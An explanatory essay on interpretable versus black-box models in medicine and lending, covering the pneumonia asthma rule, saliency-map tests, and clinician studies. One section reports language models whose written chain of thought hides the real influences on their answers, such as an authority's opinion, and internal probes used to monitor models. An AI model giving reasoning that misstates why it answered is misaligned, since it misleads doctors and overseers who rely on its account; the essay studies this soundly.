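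### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

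Their decision came from a second program, whose rules people could read. It had learned the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

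Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die. The records show only the 5% death rate for asthmatics. A model trained on these records puts asthmatics in the low-risk group, and a hospital that follows the model treats them as outpatients, where their risk of death is 25%.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as training it without asthmatic patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

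Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, heart disease also lowered it, and the 1990s network had probably learned the same patterns for chest pain and heart disease without anyone knowing.

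In the additive model, each curve averages zero across the training patients, so an expert can delete the asthma term without shifting the average score. Deleting it does not reveal the true risk, because the data cannot show what happens to asthmatics who stay at home. A doctor who redraws the term has to supply that knowledge.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana and colleagues compared the AUROC of interpretable and black-box models for predicting pneumonia deaths and 30-day hospital readmission.

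| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Logistic regression, the simplest method, did worst on both tasks, though only by a small margin for pneumonia. The additive models closed the gap. The comparison did not include a rerun of the old neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they would have roughly matched the best additive model.

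The second task also shows that a model can become harder to read as it becomes more accurate. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a doctor could review in an afternoon. The readmission model has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they affect a given patient's prediction, and usually fewer than 100 matter. Sorting helps a doctor understand that prediction, but a dangerous rule that applies to few patients could easily go unread.

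Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule list above had rates of true and false positives similar to those of COMPAS.

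This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence against black boxes in general. Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and that it would probably count as interpretable if the company published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable methods predicted rearrest about equally well. Rearrest may also be so hard to predict from records that no method can do much better than the others.

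The comparison does show a practical benefit of short models. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 factors incorrectly, and the errors are independent, 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With three factors, the share is 3%.

In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team won a prize with an interpretable additive model instead. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

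Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. She calls this collection the Rashomon set and reasons that if it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found is the same fact viewed as a problem. A simple model picked from the set matches the others on the developer's data, but the argument doesn't imply that it will match them at a new hospital. Rudin offers the argument as a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

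There is less evidence that interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes on images. Rudin says prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but her example is bird photographs. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies used any form of explainability, mostly Grad-CAM, and that inherently interpretable designs remain largely unexplored. Studies with explanations had slightly better tumour outlines (an overlap score of 0.916 against 0.891), but the difference was not significant. Even a significant difference would not have shown whether interpretable models are as accurate, because Grad-CAM leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

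Developers can sometimes turn free text into columns of data first, as Caruana and colleagues did with summaries of doctors' notes. A chatbot that answers any medical question has no interpretable substitute. In other cases, there may be no interpretable model only because nobody has tried to build one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try.

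### The case for relying on validation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should come first. *“Just” accuracy* (2022) recounts his point that physicians often cannot explain why a treatment works, and that people don't value the treatment less because of this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is interpretable exposes patients to avoidable errors for the sake of an unmeasured benefit.

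*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of post-hoc explanations. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes one of these weaknesses, the interpretability gap. When a saliency map marks part of a lung, the doctor has to guess what about that part affected the model's output, and she will probably assume it was whatever she noticed there herself. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers study a model's general behaviour. For decisions about individual patients, they would rely on rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible.

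Rudin shares their distrust of post-hoc explanations, so the disagreement is about whether to replace those explanations with validation or with a model people can read. The asthma rule is a good test case. London held that the pneumonia model accurately predicted death under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, saying the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

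External validation on past cases would not have revealed the problem. Wherever hospitals sent asthmatics to intensive care, a model would have scored better by rating them low-risk. A silent trial would also have missed the problem, because doctors would have carried on treating asthmatics as before. Only a trial in which the model influenced admissions could have exposed the rule, and it would have done so by harming asthmatic patients. This is the best argument for inspecting a model before testing it on patients, at least when treatment has affected the outcomes in the training data.

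Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can discard a clinically implausible model before spending money on a trial. They think a hospital can demand both validation and explanation rather than choose between them. They reject the comparison between models and drugs, because medicine already requires specialist operators for some equipment, such as X-ray machines, so that someone can control the ways it fails. Evidence from past trials is also less durable for models than for drugs, because a new billing code can change a model's output overnight but does not change how aspirin works.

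Holm's objection concerns what a doctor can tell the patient. If a validated black box recommends removing both of a woman's breasts, her doctor can tell her how often such recommendations are right, but not why this one is better for her than a smaller operation. She needs that reason to make an informed choice. Even an accurate explanation of the model would not fully meet this need, because it would describe statistical associations. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) raises the risk that people will mistake the associations in explanations for causes, and the same risk applies to interpretable models. Caruana and colleagues warn that their own curves can change when someone adds or removes another input.

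### Readable models under distribution shift

Although the creatinine formula is fully readable, it failed when the laboratory changed its units. Being able to read a model can help someone predict how a shift will affect it, but does not protect the model from the shift.

In the pneumonia model, for example, the heart-rate curve showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates and hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. Staff had treated those rates as normal, and the data showed them as 0, which was the value for 91% of patients. At a hospital that records every heart rate, the model would score a patient with a normal rate of 75 using a part of the curve that isn't based on any data. A reviewer who sees the curve next to a count of patients at each value can spot this before the model is installed.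 With a black box, she would have to think of testing heart rate separately.

Other shifts are not visible in the model's formula. If a disease is ten times rarer at the new site, the model's curves look the same, but its predicted risks are too high. An additive model can also use a shortcut as easily as a neural network can. A term for "portable scanner" would stand out in a list, but the same information could be spread over several ordinary-looking inputs, such as ward and time of day. Interpretable models therefore need the same external validation, silent trial and recalibration as any other model.

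### Reasons for refusing credit

US law partly constrains a lender's choice of model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, whatever kind of model it uses.

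A points system makes this straightforward. One method the regulation's official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose she gets 20 points against an average of 50 for card balances, 30 against 45 for length of credit history, and 40 against 42 for income. The lender can tell her that her balances were too high and her credit history too short, and anyone can check the subtraction.

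A lender that uses a black box has to estimate the reasons for refusing an applicant, for example with SHAP. The estimate can depend on the comparison group. An applicant's main weakness might be her debt when she is compared with all applicants, but her income when she is compared only with those the lender approved. The explanation could also be unfaithful to the model, and she might then spend a year paying off a debt that had little to do with the refusal.

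Some lenders would prefer to give a counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as $1,000 less debt. This advice is useful if it is true. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, since one applicant may find it easier to reduce debt and another to find a better-paid job. A counterfactual also doesn't show which factors counted against the applicant.

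### Criteria for choosing

When the inputs are a table of meaningful variables, a hospital or bank should start with an interpretable model and use a black box only if tests show it is better. Rudin proposes that the law require companies selling black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A buyer can already ask for this, and should repeat the comparison on its own cases, including important subgroups.

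The difference in performance is easier to judge in patients than in AUROC. Suppose both models raise the same number of alerts, and the black box catches 27 of every 30 septic patients while the readable model catches 24. Choosing the readable model then means missing three more patients in every 30, which is hard to justify unless reviewers have found dangerous rules that they could remove only from that model. If the black box catches 25 of every 30 and the readable model 24, and the test included only 100 septic patients, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the readable model is the better choice.

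Readability matters more when the person deciding has information the model does not use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. A judge using a five-item score can see what is missing and allow for it. Readability also matters more when past treatment affected the recorded outcomes, when recording practices change often, or when the people affected are entitled to reasons. It helps little if the model has thousands of terms and nobody has time to review them.

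For images, a black box will often be the only accurate option, so confidence in it has to come mainly from validation. Grad-CAM and similar methods can still help developers look for shortcuts across many cases. That doesn't mean they can show a doctor that a particular answer is wrong, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) found that prospective studies of whether they reduce errors are scarce.

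A developer who chooses a black box for tabular data should also train an additive model on the same cases and have clinicians read it. The 1990s project found the asthma rule by reading one model and inferring what another had probably learned. This method can miss patterns that only the black box uses, but it takes little work and doesn't require access to the black box's internals.

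## Checking whether explanations reveal errors

Many image models display a saliency map beside each answer. The map is supposed to protect the patient, because a radiologist who sees it highlight the wrong area will distrust the answer. Researchers have tested such maps, but most of their tests are easier to pass than the one the radiologist needs, which is whether the map helps reveal errors. A map can depend on the model, highlight the right organ and match the maps from other methods, yet look much the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

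### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared its saliency maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the real labels.

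Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient, produced maps that hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in any picture without using a model. On a chest X-ray, a method like that could trace the ribs and heart clearly without giving a doctor any information about the diagnosis.

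Two other methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value. After the weights were randomised, their maps still looked like the originals, although positive and negative contributions were scrambled. This is partly because black background pixels with a value of zero give a product of zero whatever the weights are, so the object's outline stays visible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes the original sanity check depends on the images used. Its tests used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. A method that fails the original check may therefore still be useful, and passing it shows only that the map depends in some way on the model.

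### Comparing maps with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps highlight the same areas that experts do. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others independently marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. A map counted as a hit if its brightest pixel fell inside the outline.

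Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods. Its hit rate in the preprint's July 2022 version was on average 29% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and 66% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes. Grad-CAM did better on some large, diffuse findings. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap with the outlines was 56% higher than the radiologists'.

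The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.97. But even when it correctly detected a device, the map's brightest point fell on that device only 36% of the time. A doctor who rejected every answer where the brightest point missed the device would therefore have rejected almost two thirds of these correct answers.

Saporta and colleagues say that when a saliency map highlights the wrong part of an image, it is difficult to know whether the network or the saliency method is the cause. If a network identifies collapsed lungs from chest tubes, a map that highlights the tube is faithful to the network but in the wrong place. Localisation tests measure whether a map is plausible, so a faithful map of a bad model should fail them.

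### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods can rank the inputs behind the same answer differently, and both can be correct. Suppose a model's score is 2x₁ + x₂, and a case has x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each input. It ranks x₁ first, because a small change in x₁ moves the score twice as much as the same change in x₂. Multiplying the gradient by the input measures how much each input contributed to the score. The contributions are 0.2 and 3, so x₂ ranks first.

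Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that these two methods consistently disagreed on models trained with the COMPAS data, which describes defendants using seven features. One of their measures is the share of the top five features that two methods have in common. It overstates agreement on this data, because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and random sets would share 71% on average. Comparing the full rankings is more revealing. Among the six methods they compared, 10 of the 15 pairs gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants.

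Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On everyday photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same large patches (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements at work. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know what to do. A lender that has to give applicants its reasons could pick whichever method produces the most convenient ones. Intensive-care staff may be less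 concerned about disagreement. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 clinicians, who did not see it as a major concern if the alerts were accurate.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model, since methods that use similar calculations can share the same mistake. To judge an explanation, a tester needs a model whose real reasons are known.

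### Planting a shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues made such models by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray and pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background.

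They measured each network's reliance on the shortcut by adding it to images the network had put in another class. A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85% of those images switched to the tagged class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each shortcut tested.

When an image contained the tag, saliency maps from the network that relied on the tag highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which would mark only the tag, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is identical. But the normal network's maps also highlighted the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though the tag had almost no effect on that network's answers, so a developer could easily have concluded wrongly that the normal network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background. If a developer looked only at images without the tag, the maps had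 no tag in the corner to highlight.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts beforehand and saw no explanations gave both the normal model and the one with a shortcut a median score of 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, the shortcut model's median fell to 3, a sign of doubt but not rejection. One kind, which lists the training images that most influenced an answer, also lowered the normal model's median to 3.

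Among participants who knew what to look for, only those using TCAV rejected the shortcut model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affects the output, so it can only test for shortcuts someone has thought of.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way of comparing explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues, more hopefully, that some methods may be able to expose shortcuts that nobody suspected. Even then, finding that a model uses a shortcut does not show that it is wrong about a particular patient.

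### Wrong answers at a new hospital

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria directly tested the claim about individual patients in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They used X-rays from NIH to train a convolutional network, the traditional design for images, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They tested both networks on 25,554 X-rays from three sites: NIH (using different patients), Stanford Hospital, and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each network judged up to 12 possible findings per X-ray, for 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings it flagged at each site were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to catch.

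The Grad-CAM maps often highlighted the wrong place. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Single points marked by other radiologists fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

A warning system needs a number it can calculate without the right answer. The researchers used enrichment, which is the share of the map's colour that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image the chest fills. Enrichment is 1 if the colour is spread evenly, and 1.5 if the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the colour.

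They then compared how well enrichment and confidence separated correct flags from wrong ones. Confidence here means how far the network's score was from its operating threshold. The first two columns of figures give the failure-detection AUROC. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used confidence and the network's consistency on a mirror image. They had fitted this detector at NIH, as a developer would before selling the product.

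| Network and site | Confidence | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance at identifying errors everywhere except in the convolutional network's Hanoi results. After allowing for sampling error, Chapagai and colleagues ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. Confidence was a modest guide to errors, but more useful than the map. When they kept the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi, the share that was wrong fell from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50%, and at NIH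 the same rule raised it from 64% to 65%.

In Hanoi, enrichment was somewhat informative, but adding it made the detector worse. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentrated maps were associated with correct answers, so the detector adjusted in the wrong direction.

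A different mix of findings can produce this kind of reversal. Suppose a network's maps are concentrated when it flags an enlarged heart and diffuse when it flags a hazy patch. At one hospital, 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the patch flags are correct. At another, the figures are 70% and 40%. Flags with concentrated maps are then less likely to be correct than those with diffuse maps at the first hospital and more likely at the second, even if the map gives no information about whether any particular heart is enlarged. The real data fit this account fairly well, because enrichment within individual findings was typically close to chance at both NIH and Hanoi. Differences in labelling may also have contributed. A program extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, so some flags counted as wrong were probably right.

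Refitting the detector with labelled local cases did not clearly improve its detection of wrong flags at any site. It did help find diseases the networks had missed, raising AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. A hospital with labelled cases would probably gain more by using them to reset the operating threshold. At the NIH threshold, the transformer detected none of the edema at Stanford, although it still ranked those X-rays reasonably well.

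### Why a class activation map only rearranges the score

For many convolutional networks, simple algebra explains part of this result. The last layer produces the grids of numbers that Grad-CAM uses, A₁, A₂ and so on. In the network above there are 1,024 grids, each with N = 100 cells. The network averages each grid, multiplies the average by a weight wₖ, and adds the results to a constant b. The score for a diagnosis is

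z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

where u runs over the cells. The order of addition makes no difference, so the same score is

z = b + (1/N) Σᵤ M(u), where M(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u)

M is the class activation map. Its average over all the cells is exactly the score minus the constant.

Grad-CAM produces nearly the same map. Raising one cell of grid k by a small amount changes the score by wₖ/N times that amount, so Grad-CAM's weight for the grid is wₖ/N. Its map is therefore M divided by N, with negative values set to zero.

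A four-cell map with values of 8, 0, 0 and 0 has the same average as one with values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, so both give the same score. The map shows only how the evidence is spread over the image. Because it is computed from the same grids and weights as the score, it isn't an independent check. If the network has mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour, the map will show strong evidence for a tumour at the shadow.

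The location of the evidence did not help identify wrong flags, because the evidence behind them was usually in the chest, as it was for correct flags. Location could have added information, since the score does not record it and enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence among flagged findings. The algebra does not apply to the transformer, which has no averaging step of this kind, but LIME and SHAP maps of the transformer were no better than chance, or close to it, at every site.

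The study is a preprint, and it reduces each map to one number, enrichment. This number does not distinguish colour on the diseased lung from colour on the healthy one, a difference a radiologist would notice at once. Chapagai and colleagues did not test the maps with readers, so their results do not show whether radiologists would catch more errors with the maps than without them. They also found large disagreement between explanation methods, and suggest that it might behave differently as a warning sign.

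### Reasoning that a language model writes

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A doctor can question a sentence more easily than a coloured patch. But the written reasons, like a confidence level the model states in words, may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with features that never appeared in the written explanations, as *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recounts. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives examples of such features, including a pattern in where the correct answers appear in the prompt's worked examples, or a remark attributing an answer to an authority. A medical model could similarly adopt a senior doctor's mistaken opinion and justify it entirely with the patient's symptoms.

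Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions between answers to paired questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether drug A is safer than drug B, then yes again when asked whether B is safer than A. If it gives a different argument each time, the arguments cannot both be its real reason. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not completely faithful.

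In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on 100 MedQA questions. They removed one step at a time from a model's written reasoning and ran the model again. According to *A rubric landscape*, only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, and removals improved answers about as often as they made them worse.

The test can miss steps that matter, so this result may overstate how much of the reasoning has no effect on the answer. If a raised troponin level and an abnormal heart tracing each point to a heart attack, removing either one leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The model may also infer a missing step from those around it. A better test would remove related steps together, and would also run the complete reasoning repeatedly to measure how often the answer changes when nothing is removed.

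A hospital can apply the same idea to the case instead of the reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) deletes text from clinical cases and records whether the answer changes. If a model says it suspects sepsis because of low blood pressure, a tester can delete the blood pressure and ask again. The paper warns that accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are misleading signs of faithfulness. For example, five models might reach the right diagnosis from a familiar phrase in the case but credit the laboratory results in their explanations.

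*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint experiments are too harsh because they count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it omits the hint. Its analysis separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. In several settings, reasoning produced under a hint affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint. This is a fair objection to the claim that such reasoning never affects the answer, but a doctor reading it would still have no way of knowing that the hint, such as a senior colleague's opinion, had shaped the argument.

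Written reasoning can expose some errors even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. ChatGPT Health sometimes listed the warning signs of an emergency and then advised waiting, a contradiction that a careful reader could catch. When the reasoning coherently supports a wrong answer, reading it closely may not help. Chapagai and colleagues propose testing written explanations the way they tested maps, by checking whether the explanations detect errors at a new hospital better than the model's confidence does.

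### Reading the model's internal activations

Some researchers examine the inside of the model instead of relying on what it writes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an input. A probe might learn to detect whether a question can be answered from the text supplied. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

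A probe that detected when a model lacked the information to answer would provide a useful warning. But probes are also trained on examples, so they can fail under distribution shift, just like the models they monitor.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested detectors of whether a question is answerable. On familiar kinds of question, linear probes were about 90% accurate and the best sparse-autoencoder features about 80%. On other datasets, results varied widely. A few features stayed accurate on some of these datasets, but a user would need labelled examples from the new setting to identify those features.

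*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary logistic regression on a model's activations with probes built on sparse autoencoders. It used eight datasets with distribution shifts, such as a different language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better on these datasets, although sparse autoencoders may make a detector easier to understand.

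A probe can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose pneumonia raises one of a model's internal numbers by 1, a tumour lowers it by 1, and no patient in the training data has both. A probe that reports pneumonia whenever the number is positive works perfectly on those patients. In a patient with both diseases, the effects cancel and the probe misses the pneumonia. This can happen because a model may represent more concepts than it has internal numbers, so some numbers have to represent more than one concept.

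*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on such combinations. In a small artificial example, sparse coding recovered the concepts by running a new search on each input for the few concepts that would account for it. None of these three studies used clinical records, so a hospital would have to test an internal detector on its own unfamiliar cases before relying on it.

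### Finding shortcuts across many cases

Explanations have worked better for developers, who want to know what a model relies on in general. Developers can compare hundreds of explanations and test their suspicions with experiments. In a well-known demonstration that Adebayo and colleagues cite in the 2022 study, LIME showed that a network identified wolves by the snow in the background. In DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19, saliency maps highlighted the markers at the edge of the X-ray.

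The planted-shortcut experiments suggest how to do this well. A developer who suspects a visible shortcut, such as a tag on an X-ray, should make maps for images that contain it, and for the diagnosis it is likely to favour. Maps can highlight a tag that has no effect on the model's output, so she should use them to decide what to test, then run the test by editing images. For example, if the maps highlight the tag in many X-rays that the model labels as pneumonia, she can paste the tag onto 200 X-rays that the model labelled as clear. If 170 of them switch to pneumonia, the model depends on the tag, and if only six do, the maps probably raised a false alarm.

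Finding subtle shortcuts such as blur requires other methods, like tabulating the diagnosis against scanner and ward or training a classifier to detect differences in sharpness.

Maps can also show that something has changed at a new site. For five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare, the convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at NIH. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A change in the average map is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the answers have become less reliable.

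## Measuring how people respond to advice and explanations

An informative explanation protects a patient only if the doctor notices what is wrong and changes her answer. Researchers have to test doctors to find out whether this happens, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers choose to measure.

### Separating right advice from wrong

A useful experiment compares people who decide alone, people who see the model's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. Researchers need the first group to measure whether the advice helps, and the second to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice.

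The experiment also has to report the cases with right advice and wrong advice separately. Let a be the share of cases the model gets right, G the gain in people's accuracy when the advice is right, and L the loss when it is wrong. The overall change in accuracy is

aG − (1 − a)L

Suppose advice alone improves people's decisions by 10 points when the model is right and worsens them by 10 when it is wrong, and adding an explanation raises the gain to 14 and the loss to 30. If the model is right 90% of the time, people improve by an average of 8 points with advice alone and 9.6 with the explanation, so the explanation looks worthwhile. If a distribution shift lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, people improve by 4 points with advice alone and 0.8 with the explanation.

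Automation bias appears when people follow wrong advice, and the opposite error appears when they dismiss good advice. Agreement with a wrong answer does not prove automation bias, because some people would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a study designed with this in mind. Its hypothesis was that physicians would be more likely to give the AI's wrong diagnosis when they could see it than when they could not.

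### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of advice from a model with a known flaw in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions and viewed X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without advice, three with advice from a standard model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heat maps explaining the advice.

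The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them. The 2.3-point difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from heat maps, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would not have made up for the harm the biased model caused.

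These heat maps could warn clinicians that a model was biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. They may not have understood the colours. They may also have thought the map was imprecise, which would have been reasonable because maps from accurate models often highlight the wrong place too.

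In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the advice came with explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the explanations helped the dermatologists reject errors.

### Explanations in words

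A written explanation is easier to understand than a heat map, but it can also be more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 short cases with scans (2,020 assessments in total). One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

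The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. The short diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, 30% of radiologists' answers matched it in the step-by-step group, 63% to 80% in the list group, and 25% to 31% in the short-diagnosis group. The reasoning therefore gave little or no more protection than the short diagnosis, which came with almost no explanation.

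The model was also more accurate in the step-by-step format, getting 80% of the cases right, compared with 75% for the short diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That analysis discards many cases, though, and step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. The evidence that this format leads to better decisions is promising but not settled.

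### How the effect depends on expertise

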